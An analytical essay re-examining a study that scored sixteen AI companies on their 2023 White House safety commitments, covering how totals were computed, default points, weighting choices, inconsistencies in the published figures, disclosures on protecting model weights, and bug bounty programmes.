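The main objection to the study is that a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. Seven of the 30 indicators cover the pledge on public reporting. For the other 23, the scorers were mostly looking for proof the companies had never agreed to provide.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and that it may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. But they see fewer good reasons, beyond commercial interests, for secrecy about work on society's greatest challenges.

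In reply, the researchers point to how publicly the companies made their promises. They also argue that most companies could probably publish at least some more information without harming their finances, reputation or security. For each indicator on model weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to get the point, which suggests that the others could disclose more too.

This is a good reason to expect companies to disclose more, but a weaker reason to treat silence as a failure to act. The study's wording sometimes doesn't distinguish between failing to disclose an action and failing to take it. Its title is a question about whether companies "make good" on their commitments, and its results describe companies as satisfying or not satisfying indicators.

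News coverage can blur the distinction further. Stanford HAI's *Rishi Bommasani*, a profile page for one of the study's four authors, lists an August 2025 Fast Company article in which he discussed the study, headlined "Biden-era AI safety promises aren't holding up, and Apple's the weakest link". The scores support the second half of that headline if "weakest" refers to what Apple had published, but they cannot establish how many promises Apple had broken.

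Secrecy cannot fully explain the low scores, because companies missed more than a third of the points even on the pledge that required them to publish. They did somewhat better on that pledge, receiving 64% of the points for public reporting and 50% of all other points, including those awarded by default. Companies should do better there if secrecy is the main cause of low scores, but the comparison is only suggestive because some criteria are much stricter than others.

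The objection is strongest for the indicators on sharing information. To earn those points, a company has to share non-public information, and the scorers need public evidence that it did. Anthropic and OpenAI earned points for sharing with the US government because NIST announced its agreements with them. Another company could have briefed officials just as thoroughly in private and earned no points.

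A score of zero for bug bounties is fairly good evidence that a company did not do what it promised. A company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to tell at least some of them that it will pay, and usually benefits from telling everyone. If a careful search finds no bounty, there probably isn't a public one, although the company could still run a small programme by invitation. A zero for detecting insider threats is much weaker evidence, because the company could have an excellent programme that it prefers not to discuss.

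## Company totals and how the points are added up

Each company total is the company's points divided by the number of indicators:

company total = points ÷ 30

OpenAI's 25 points give it a score of 83.3%. A point for describing what a model can do counts as much as a point for running a programme to catch insider threats.

The table gives all sixteen totals, based on the latest individual scores from Wang and colleagues.

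| Company | Points | Company total | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
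| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The mean total is 53.3%, or 16 out of 30 points, and the median is 50%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread around the mean, is 19.5 percentage points, or nearly six points.

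Wang and colleagues sort the companies into three groups by standard deviation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are at least one standard deviation above the mean, Apple is at least one below it, and the other eleven are in between. This puts Amazon and Meta in the same group as Stability AI, which has nine fewer points. Microsoft makes the top group by only half a percentage point.

The gaps between totals in the table suggest a better grouping, with six companies at 20 to 25 points, nine at 11 to 16, and Apple at 4. Within each of the first two groups, no company is more than two points from the next.

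Some indicators do little to separate the companies. All sixteen companies got the points for reporting capabilities and for joining a forum, and none got the point for helping citizens understand AI, so the effective scale ran from 2 to 29. At least fourteen companies got the point on seven of the indicators, and three or fewer got it on another five. The other eighteen indicators therefore account for most of the differences between totals.

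### Forum members and early signatories

The six highest-scoring companies were also the only signatories in the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. They average 74.4%, while the other ten average 40.7%. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of these six companies taking the top six places would be 1 in 8,008.

Part of the gap exists because Forum membership itself earns points. The scorers accepted it as evidence for two indicators under the second pledge: that a company shares information with other companies, and that its forum shares information on risks. All six members got both points. Companies outside the Forum could earn them in other ways, but few did. IBM and Salesforce got the first point for belonging to the AI Alliance, another industry group, and Stability AI got the second for its commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material.

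Dropping both indicators leaves 28. On those, Forum members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1% (calculated from the published scores). The gap narrows from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so the points for membership explain only about a tenth of the original gap.

The rest of the gap is spread across all eight pledges, with Forum members averaging higher on each. The difference is largest for outside reporting of flaws, where members received 9 of 12 available points and the other companies received 2 of 20. It is smallest for provenance, where members received every point and the others received 88%.

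The main reason is probably that the pledges describe the kind of work Forum members do. Four Forum members made all five models that the White House named as examples of the industry frontier in July 2023. A company that sells access to a large general-purpose model has commercial reasons to test it for misuse and publish a long technical report about it. A company such as Palantir, which mostly sells software built around other companies' models, has less to test and report.

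Richer companies do not always score higher. Apple and Nvidia, among the richest companies in the world, have 4 and 15 points respectively, while the much smaller Anthropic has 24.

The Forum may also have helped its members keep their promises. Wang and colleagues note that it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, but they link those reports to a different set of promises, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum that same month, only seven months before the cut-off for evidence, and they have the lowest totals of the six members. Longer membership may have helped the other four, or the companies most interested in safety may have been the ones that founded the Forum. Distinguishing these explanations would require scores from before and after each company joined, but the rubric study scored each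 company only once.

The second pattern is that companies that signed earlier scored higher on average. The seven July 2023 signatories average 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September average 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the July group's business practices fit the pledges better. They doubt that extra time to publish evidence explains the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months. They are probably right, because the July group's head start was less than eight weeks.

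But the signing date may not matter at all once Forum membership is taken into account. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum, and none of the September signatories did. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, which is below the September average. The scores give no evidence that signing early made a difference, though one company is too few to show that it didn't.

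Apple signed last and is the only company for which timing could matter, but it would have needed seven more points to tie the next-lowest companies.

### Points for pledges that do not apply

These totals include default points, which the scorers gave when an indicator did not apply to a company. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI got all four provenance points this way. Amazon got one default point, for marking audio. Palantir also got three default points for protecting model weights, because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

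Default points make up 36 of the 256 points that the companies received, or 14%. They matter most near the middle and bottom of the table. They account for 7 of Palantir's 14 points and 4 of Inflection's 11.

Default points are defensible because a company that makes no images has none to mark, and giving it four zeros would penalize it for its choice of products. However, a default point adds as much to the total as a point for real work. Google built a watermarking system, SynthID, and a tool for detecting its marks, and it scored 100% on provenance. Cohere also scored 100%, without needing either.

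The scorers also applied the rule unevenly to model weights. Palantir and Scale AI both have software platforms as their flagship products, yet Palantir got three default points and Scale AI got three zeros. The scorers may have considered Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI adapted for military use, but they did not give this as a reason in their notes. Three default points would raise Scale AI's total to 15, level with Nvidia and Salesforce in eighth place, while three zeros would lower Palantir's to 11, which would tie it for the second-lowest total.

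The third pledge covers only unpublished model weights, so a similar question arises for companies such as Meta and Stability AI, whose flagship models have published weights. They got no default points for model weights either.

A fairer method is to leave out the indicators that do not apply, removing them from both halves of the fraction:

adjusted total = (points − default points) ÷ (30 − default points)

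This gives Anthropic 20 ÷ 26, or 76.9%, and Palantir 7 ÷ 23, or 30.4%. The method amounts to assuming that a company would have done as well on the missing indicators as on the rest, which is a guess, but a more plausible one than assuming a perfect score.

The next table compares three ways of calculating the totals, with each company's rank in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The final column weights each pledge equally and keeps the default points.

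| Company | Published method | Without default points | Pledges weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% (1) | 83.3% (1) | 85.0% (1) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% (2) | 76.9% (2) | 77.1% (2) |
| Google | 76.7% (3) | 76.7% (3) | 72.2% (4) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% (4) | 73.3% (4) | 73.5% (3) |
| Amazon | 66.7% (5=) | 65.5% (6) | 60.7% (6) |
| Meta | 66.7% (5=) | 66.7% (5) | 63.1% (5) |
| IBM | 53.3% (7) | 46.2% (7) | 44.0% (7) |
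| Nvidia | 50.0% (8=) | 42.3% (8=) | 42.0% (10) |
| Salesforce | 50.0% (8=) | 42.3% (8=) | 43.6% (9) |
| Palantir | 46.7% (10) | 30.4% (14) | 43.9% (8) |
| Cohere | 43.3% (11) | 34.6% (12) | 35.0% (12) |
| Scale AI | 40.0% (12) | 30.8% (13) | 35.6% (11) |
| Adobe | 36.7% (13=) | 36.7% (10=) | 34.5% (13) |
| Inflection | 36.7% (13=) | 26.9% (15) | 33.5% (14) |
| Stability AI | 36.7% (13=) | 36.7% (10=) | 30.1% (15) |
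| Apple | 13.3% (16) | 13.3% (16) | 11.2% (16) |
| Mean | 53.3% | 48.9% | 49.1% |

Removing default points barely changes the order at the top, although it nearly erases Anthropic's lead over Google. The changes are larger further down, where Palantir falls from tenth to fourteenth and Adobe and Stability AI rise from joint thirteenth to joint tenth. Adobe and Stability AI make image generators, so they had to earn their provenance points, and the published totals rank them behind companies that got the same points by default.

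Without default points, Apple still comes last, but it is about 14 percentage points behind Inflection, compared with 23 behind the next-lowest companies in the published totals.

Removing the default points also widens the gap between Forum members and other companies, because most of those points went to companies outside the Forum. Without them, members average 73.7% and the others 34.0%, a gap of about 40 percentage points. Also removing the two indicators that reward Forum membership narrows the gap to about 37 points. The published gap of 34 points is therefore too small overall, because the default points reduce it by more than the membership points increase it.

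### Weighting by indicator or by pledge

The published totals give each indicator equal weight, so pledges with more indicators count for more. Public reporting makes up 23% of a company's total, while outside reporting of flaws makes up 7%. The four pledges in the White House's trust category make up 60% of the total, and the two security pledges make up 17%.

Another option is to average a company's percentage scores on the eight pledges, so that each pledge makes up 12.5% of the total. This lowers the mean to 49%, mainly because public reporting, where companies did relatively well, loses almost half its weight, while protecting model weights and outside reporting of flaws, where they did badly, count for more.

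Microsoft then moves ahead of Google. Google has 16 of the 18 points under trust and 2 of the 5 under security, while Microsoft has 14 under trust and 4 under security, so their order depends on how much weight security gets. Meta also moves ahead of Amazon. Nvidia drops from joint eighth to tenth because it earned 6 of its 15 points for public reporting.

Palantir rises to eighth under equal weighting because default points give it 100% on two pledges, provenance and model weights, which account for 25 of its 43.9 percentage points. Equal weighting gives default points more influence when they cover an entire pledge, so it works better once they are removed. With equal weighting and no default points, Palantir's total is 25%, the third-lowest, and the mean for all sixteen companies is 44%.

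The White House did not rank the pledges, so the right weighting is unclear from its text. Equal weight for each pledge seems closer to what the companies signed, a list of eight promises. But it gives single scoring decisions a large effect on pledges with few points. One point for a bug bounty is worth 6.3 percentage points, while a point for public reporting is worth 1.8. Companies can also meet the bounty pledge with either a new scheme or an existing one, yet the rubric gives full marks only to companies with points for both. Equal weighting nearly doubles the penalty from that questionable rule.

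Under every method here, OpenAI comes first, Apple comes last, and the six Forum members fill the top six places. The order within the middle group is much less stable. For instance, the claim that Palantir did better than Adobe depends entirely on default points.

### Why the published figures disagree

The study's reported average varies by source. Wang and colleagues posted the study in August 2025, revised it in September and published it in conference proceedings in October. The abstracts on the proceedings website and in the listing for NeurIPS, another AI conference, give an average of 52%. The revised preprint's abstract gives 53%. The conference paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results.

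The first two averages come from different sets of scores. An older results section in Wang and colleagues gives a mean of 52.3%, which corresponds to 251 points out of 480. The latest scores add up to 256 points, or 53.3%. Comparing the older pledge averages with the newer totals accounts for the five extra points:

- Palantir gained three default points for model weights.
- Salesforce gained one point for sharing information with other companies, because of its membership in the AI Alliance.
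- Scale AI gained one point, apparently for the same indicator.

The 54% may be a rounding error, or it may come from a set of scores with one more point, since 257 out of 480 is 53.5%, which rounds to 54%. The indicator scores support 53.3%, so that is the figure to use.

Palantir's default points also explain why the study has two averages for the pledge on model weights. Companies received 8 of the 48 available points (17%) without the default points and 11 (23%) with them. The conference paper uses 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results.

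The results section also still describes the older scores. It reports eleven companies at 0% on model weights and none at 100%, but with the default points Palantir has 100% and only ten companies have 0%. The higher average is inconsistent with the older description, because if eleven companies had no points and the other five had at most two out of three, the average could not exceed 21%. The 17% figure is a better measure of what companies disclosed about protecting their weights, because the default points do not represent any disclosure.

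The same problem affects two company totals. The conference paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 11 points each (36.7%), while the latest scores give Palantir 14 and Scale AI 12. The paper's mean of 53.3% is correct only with the newer totals, since the older ones would give 52.5%.

The older results section contains larger errors. It lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83.3%, the same as OpenAI, and Google at 80.0%. If those totals were right, the six Forum members would average 77.2%, but the same section gives their average as 74.4%. The conference paper corrects the totals for Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

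The latest scores still contain one discrepancy. Scale AI has 12 points in the main table of scores but only 11 in the appendix that explains each decision. The difference is probably the point for sharing information with other companies. In the conference paper, nine companies (56.3%) received that point, and Scale AI seems to be the ninth. In the appendix, however, it gets no point for this because its partnerships were mainly commercial. This may be a data entry mistake, since Scale AI and Salesforce are next to each other in the study's tables and their order varies.

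The appendix is more convincing because it gives a reason. If the appendix is right, Scale AI's total is 36.7%, the same as Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI, and the overall mean is 53.1%. Without default points, Scale AI would then tie with Inflection at 26.9%.

None of these corrections changes the overall mean by much more than a percentage point, but they can change a single company's total by up to ten. Totals quoted for Palantir or Scale AI therefore need a note saying which set of scores they come from. In January 2026, the preprint's version history listed only the August and September 2025 versions, with no later correction or re-scoring.

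## Protecting model weights, the lowest-scoring pledge

Companies earned only 8 of the 48 points available for protecting their model weights. This score of 17% (23% with Palantir's default points) was the lowest for any pledge. Wang and colleagues find this especially concerning because many other AI policies address weight security, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

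### What a company had to show

Under the third pledge, companies treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", but the White House did not set a level of security for the secure environment, the insider threat programme or the limits on access. The environment has to be "appropriately" secure, and the insider programme has to match the company's protection of its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protects those secrets badly could therefore meet the insider part of the pledge with a bad programme.

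The criteria do not address the quality of the safeguards either. A company earns each point by publishing something specific enough about its models:

- **Secure environment.** The controls must protect the weights themselves, so general good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity does not count. Cohere got no point for using SOC 2, a common auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. Apple got none for Private Cloud Compute, which keeps users' AI requests private but, according to the scorers, does not address the security of weights.
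- **Insider threat detection.** The programme must relate to the company's models or AI services.
- **Limited access.** The company must restrict access to the weights to staff whose role requires it. Limits on access to data and code, such as Inflection's, do not count.

Being this specific makes sense because weights are a small set of files that a thief can use without the rest of the company's systems, and ordinary office security may not stop an employee from copying them. But a company that keeps its weights in the same well-guarded cloud as everything else is protecting them, even if it never mentions the weights publicly.

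### Who earned the eight points

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat detection | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI earned no points. The scorers found no evidence in 17 of the 30 cases where these companies received a zero, and found related evidence that did not meet the criterion in the other 13.

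OpenAI's evidence is the clearest. In 2024 it described the systems its researchers use to train models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, they include AccessManager, an in-house tool that gives staff only the access they need, for a limited time. OpenAI had also built controls specifically for unreleased weights.

Anthropic's point for a secure environment is based on *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which the company posted four days after the White House announced the pledges. The post recommends "two-party control", under which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee has to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" this and two standards for secure software development, so the scorers gave it the point before the work was finished.

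Anthropic earned its second point because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mentions an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues say no other company disclosed one. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that they restrict access to weights. That was strict, since Anthropic's 2023 post recommends basing access on business need for every system used to train or host frontier models.

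Both of Microsoft's points come from a statement it prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Before the summit, the UK government had asked leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas, including security controls for model weights and other assets. Microsoft described security controls specific to its models and strict control of access to its AI technology. It also logs access requests to find anomalies, which sounds a lot like insider threat detection, but the scorers gave it no point for this.

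Google's point is harder to defend. The scorers awarded it because Google limits access to necessary personnel for business purposes, with no mention of weights. Cohere had published a very similar statement, that only employees who need "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" for their role can use them. The scorers gave Cohere a zero because access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. By that standard, Google should have got a zero too, and perhaps so should Microsoft, whose point for access was given for controls on "AI technology" in general.

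The pledge would have the lowest average even if these borderline decisions had gone the other way. Taking away the access points from Google and Microsoft would leave 6 points out of 48. Reading the criteria generously and giving access points to Anthropic and Cohere would bring the total to 10.

### A stated intention and a service for clients

Meta (2023) also answered the British request, but it largely repeated the pledge in the future tense, saying it "will limit access" to the weights and "will have in place" a robust programme for detecting insider threats. The scorers gave this no points because a stated intention does not show that a company has acted.

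Meta's use of the future tense may have been accurate rather than evasive. It was writing about frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", which for the July signatories meant models more powerful than any then on the market. If Meta had no such model in October 2023, it did not yet have those weights to protect.

But the scorers seem to have overlooked a sentence in the same statement. Meta wrote, in the present tense, that the computing environments it uses to train and evaluate AI models "are supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs". This appears to meet the criterion, which requires only a programme related to the company's models or AI services. Meta's sentence is vague, but so is the evidence for several points given to other companies. This point would raise Meta's total from 20 to 21, and Anthropic would no longer be the only company with a disclosed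 insider threat programme.

IBM sells security services to other companies, including a product for managing accounts with special access rights. But the scorers gave it three zeros because it did not clearly disclose that it used these security practices when training its own Granite models. Nvidia and Salesforce got zeros for insider threat detection for much the same reason.

The scorers were right not to treat IBM's product page as a statement about IBM's own models, because it describes what customers can buy, though it would be surprising if IBM sold such protection and did not use it. They may have been less careful with Amazon, whose point rests on a post called *A Secure Approach to Generative AI with AWS*. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, so the post may mainly describe protection for customers' models. If it does, Amazon got a point for the kind of evidence that earned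 IBM a zero.

### Weak security, secrecy or a poor fit

Some companies may protect their weights badly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND report to support their view that weight security remains a clear challenge. Lack of money only partly excuses this, because Anthropic argued in 2023 that even new AI companies without large resources could implement two-party control. But the scores measure disclosure, so a low score is poor evidence of weak security.

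Companies may also keep quiet because talking about security can weaken it, as Wang and colleagues concede. An attacker would benefit from knowing where the weights are, which software protects them and which alarms exist.

However, the criteria do not require any of that. One sentence saying that a company runs an insider threat programme for its AI systems would earn a point and tell an attacker almost nothing useful. It might even deter an employee considering copying the weights. OpenAI went much further than necessary by naming the products it uses to verify identities and run its computing clusters. Companies therefore have good security reasons to withhold details, but these don't justify disclosing nothing at all.

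Wang and colleagues reply that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company. This shows that each kind of disclosure is possible, but it is less convincing as proof that every company could make all three, because none did. Anthropic was the only company they counted as disclosing an insider programme, and Meta's overlooked sentence strengthens their argument by adding a second example.

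Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company that keeps its security measures secret has strong safeguards or weak ones. A company with poor safeguards has the strongest reason to keep quiet, and it can give the same explanation for its silence as a company with excellent ones.

The pledge also fits some signatories badly. It covers only unreleased weights, but six of the ten companies that scored zero had published the weights of their flagship models: Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. A seventh, Scale AI, mostly does not build models, and Wang and colleagues use weight security as their example of a pledge that makes little sense for such companies.

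This does not excuse those companies entirely. Even a developer that publishes its weights has to protect them before release, while it may still be testing whether the model is dangerous. It may also have models that it never publishes. Meta's 2023 statement, for instance, mentions proprietary models that the company trains for consumer products.

Looking only at companies that kept their flagship model's weights private gives a rough test of this explanation. The seven that did, Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Inflection and OpenAI, together earned 6 of 21 points, or 29%. That is well above 17%, so the poor fit explains part of the low score, but it is still below the average for every other pledge. Adobe, Apple and Inflection earned no points even though the pledge suits them. Their scores don't show whether their security is weak or they just haven't disclosed it.

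### Disclosures since the cut-off

Anthropic has published much more since the end of 2024. In May 2025 it introduced a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, described in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. They include more than 100 security controls, one of which requires two people to authorise access to model weights. A longer Anthropic report also lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space, these limits slow down a theft and give the company more time to notice it.

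Anthropic also disclosed that its controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. This is more informative than a yes/no score because it gives outsiders some idea of how strong the protection is meant to be. It also suggests that the company did not expect the controls to stop the most capable governments.

Other companies have mostly published conditional promises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared several developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024). Every developer had committed to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against increasingly capable thieves. A promise about future models would not earn a point under the rubric study's criteria, which require a company to have the safeguard in place.

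Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the same limitation. If a model reaches "critical risk", Meta will restrict access to a few experts and use whatever protections against theft are technically feasible and commercially available, according to *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*. But the framework makes the third pledge more relevant to Meta. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interprets it as mostly meaning that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. Meta would then have to keep those weights safe indefinitely.

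### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has done more than the pledge to make companies describe their weight security. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This requirement is very close to the third pledge, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, presented it in a California Senate press release as codifying companies' voluntary commitments.

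The law also lets companies redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This is a practical compromise between secrecy and disclosure, because companies can omit details that would help an attacker but must still address the subject. A company could still redact so much that the rest is useless, so the value of the disclosures depends on how narrowly companies use this exception.

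Developers must publish a framework if they use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Among the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the most likely to meet both thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the revenue threshold and probably also the computing threshold. Apple and Nvidia have the revenue too, but it is less clear that they have trained large enough models. The law probably doesn't cover most of the other companies that scored no points.

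Under the same criteria, a new scoring would probably change these zeros:

| Company | Zero that could change | How likely | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited access | Very likely | Two people must authorise access to weights |
| Meta | Insider threat detection | Very likely | Its 2023 statement already appears sufficient |
| Google, Meta | Secure environment | Likely | SB 53 requires a description of how they protect weights |
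| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Insider threat detection | Possible | SB 53 covers internal threats, but does not specifically require a detection programme |

Anthropic's new point would bring its total to 25, equal to OpenAI's published total. If all eight zeros in the table became points, companies would have 16 of the 48 points for this pledge, or 33%, not counting Palantir's default points. Every new point would go to a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and nine companies would still have none. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce could probably earn points by stating that their own models have the kind of protection they already sell.

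## Bug bounties and outside reports of flaws

The other security pledge, on outside reports of flaws, has the second-lowest average score. Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen companies 11 of the 32 available points, or 34%, and eight companies got none.

Two other people assessed the same pledge in 2024. In February, Adam Jones tested whether companies had a working channel for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs assessments for the tracker AI Lab Watch, looked at which flaws the bounties covered. The three assessments disagree most about Nvidia, Cohere and OpenAI.

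### One promise scored as two

The White House text lets a company either set up a new bounty, contest or prize for disclosing weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or add AI systems to an existing bounty.

The rubric study has a separate indicator for each option. A company earns the first point if it has a bounty, contest or prize that covers its flagship model and rewards reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues. The scheme must be open to outsiders, and information about how it works must be public. A company-wide bounty does not count. A company earns the second point by extending an existing bounty to AI systems.

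A company that carries out one option therefore scores 50%. Google kept its promise by extending its existing bounty to attacks specific to generative AI. The scorers gave it the second point but withheld the first because Google "did not establish bounties but has an existing bug bounty that includes AI systems". Adobe and Meta each lost a point for the same reason. Inflection lost the second point because it set up a new bounty but had no older one to extend.

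Scoring the pledge as either/or would give full marks to any company with at least one of the two points. Eight companies qualify: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pledge's average would rise from 34% to 50%, well above the averages for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges, both 35%.

The either/or reading also changes the company totals a little, since it leaves 29 indicators instead of 30. OpenAI would have 24 of 29 points (82.8%), and Anthropic and Google would tie for second with 23 (79.3%).

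The scorers gave Anthropic both points based on a single 2024 post about expanding its invite-only bounty for model safety issues, one for the bounty and one for the expansion. One could defend having two indicators on the grounds that a company with both kinds of bounty is doing more than a company with one, but a company can earn both points with one programme.

The either/or reading does not help the eight companies with no points. The scorers found no relevant evidence at IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI. At the other five, they found something related:

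- **Salesforce** had a bounty meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats, but it did not say that the bounty covered its own AI systems. In its progress report on the pledges, Salesforce counted this bounty as fulfilling its promise.
- **Palantir** had bounties that did not mention AI.
- **Scale AI** offered a prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions for AI models. The prizes rewarded good questions, and the scorers reasonably decided that this was different from rewarding reports of unsafe behaviour.
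- **Apple** had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, but the scorers did not count this as an AI system.
- **Cohere** had an invite-only bounty, but the scorers thought there was too little information to judge it.

The decisions on Apple and Cohere could have gone the other way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute exists to run AI models, so its bounty arguably covers part of an AI system, though a flaw in the servers is not a flaw in the model. Cohere's zero is hard to reconcile with the point for Inflection, whose bounty was a "closed pilot" for invited security researchers. The criterion requires public information about how to take part, and neither Cohere nor Inflection seems to have offered much. If the scorers had treated those two companies alike, either seven or nine companies would have met the pledge.

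### Jones's test reports

Jones reviewed each company's published process for receiving reports, then submitted test reports to find out whether it worked. The rubric study's scorers did not test any pledge by contacting the companies.

He was assessing promises to two governments. The American pledge aims to give outsiders a reason to report flaws. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government's requests included a more basic measure, a clear and publicly described process for receiving reports. In its guidance, the British government also asked for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws in good faith.

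Jones looked at both ordinary cybersecurity flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' accounts, and what he called model vulnerabilities, which are safety or security problems in the model itself. He defined model vulnerabilities broadly, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), attacks that extract private data, potential for misuse, bias and even generally poor performance.

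Each company got a score out of 20. A company that just listed a contact email address and answered its messages would have got 17. Jones did not score companies on whether they paid for reports, but he mentioned Google's payments as a strength.

The table compares Jones's scores with those from the rubric study. He scored Google and its AI lab Google DeepMind separately, and Apple had not yet signed the commitments.

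| Company | Jones, out of 20 | Rubric study, out of 2 | Either option met | Evidence in the rubric study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 (Google DeepMind: 18) | 1 | Yes | Existing bounty extended to generative AI |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0 | No | None found |
| Microsoft | 18 | 2 | Yes | New AI bounty; Copilot bounty |
| Inflection | 16 | 1 | Yes | Closed pilot bounty |
| Meta | 14 | 1 | Yes | Existing bounty includes its language models |
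| Anthropic | 13 | 2 | Yes | Invite-only bounty, later expanded |
| Cohere | 12 | 0 | No | Invite-only bounty, few details |
| OpenAI | 12 | 2 | Yes | Bounty launched in April 2023 |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0 | No | Bounty that does not specify its AI systems |
| Adobe | 6 | 1 | Yes | Existing bounty extended to Firefly |
| Amazon | 6 | 1 | Yes | Existing bounty includes generative AI |
| IBM | 5 | 0 | No | None found |
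| Palantir | 5 | 0 | No | Bounties that do not mention AI |
| Scale AI | 4 | 0 | No | Prizes for exam questions |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0 | No | None found |
| Apple | Not scored | 0 | No | Bounty for Private Cloud Compute |

Only Google, Microsoft and Nvidia scored above 17. The other twelve companies would have scored higher if they had provided an email address for reporting flaws and someone to answer it. Jones noted that he could find every company's press contact within minutes, and that it was always a simple email address.

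Companies did better on cybersecurity than on model vulnerabilities. Those that handled both through one process also scored higher. Jones suggested that companies might have had more practice with their cybersecurity processes or might take them more seriously.

The two sets of scores agree only loosely. Jones's scores average 13.1 out of 20 for the eight companies with at least one point in the rubric study and 8.0 for the other seven. The correlation between the two sets is 0.44 (using Google's score of 20), where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. Without Nvidia, it is 0.62.

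Nvidia got full marks from Jones and none from Wang and colleagues, and both results are probably right. Jones found Nvidia's contact point for model vulnerabilities exceptionally clear and easy to use, but the pledge requires a bounty, contest or prize, and Nvidia offered none of these.

Jones gave Cohere 12 points, the same as OpenAI, but the rubric study gave OpenAI both points and Cohere none. Outsiders could still report flaws to Cohere despite its zero. Its process was about as good as OpenAI's by Jones's standards, and it also had a bounty, which the rubric study's scorers rejected for lack of detail. In contrast, Adobe and Amazon both extended their bounties to AI and met the pledge, but Jones gave them only 6 points each.

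The ten months between Jones's assessment and the rubric study's cut-off may explain some of the differences. Anthropic, for example, expanded its bounty in August 2024, too late for Jones to consider.

The rubric study is the better guide to compliance with the White House commitments because Jones did not score incentives. Jones's scores are better evidence of whether a person who finds a flaw can get a company to listen, and he relied less on companies' own statements. However, a reply to a test message does not show how a company would handle a serious flaw, and a missing reply could be the fault of one overworked employee.

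It also seems slightly unfair to hold every company to the British standard. According to Jones's table, eight companies had made commitments only to the White House, and they average 7.8 points. The seven that had made commitments to both governments average 14.1, or 13.9 with Google DeepMind's score in place of Google's. But the British request may not have caused the difference, since most of those seven were also among the largest developers.

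### OpenAI's bounty and its models

OpenAI is one of three companies with full marks for this pledge in the rubric study, but Stein-Perlman thought it had broken the pledge. A year after the first companies signed, he told the AI newsletter Transformer that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*).

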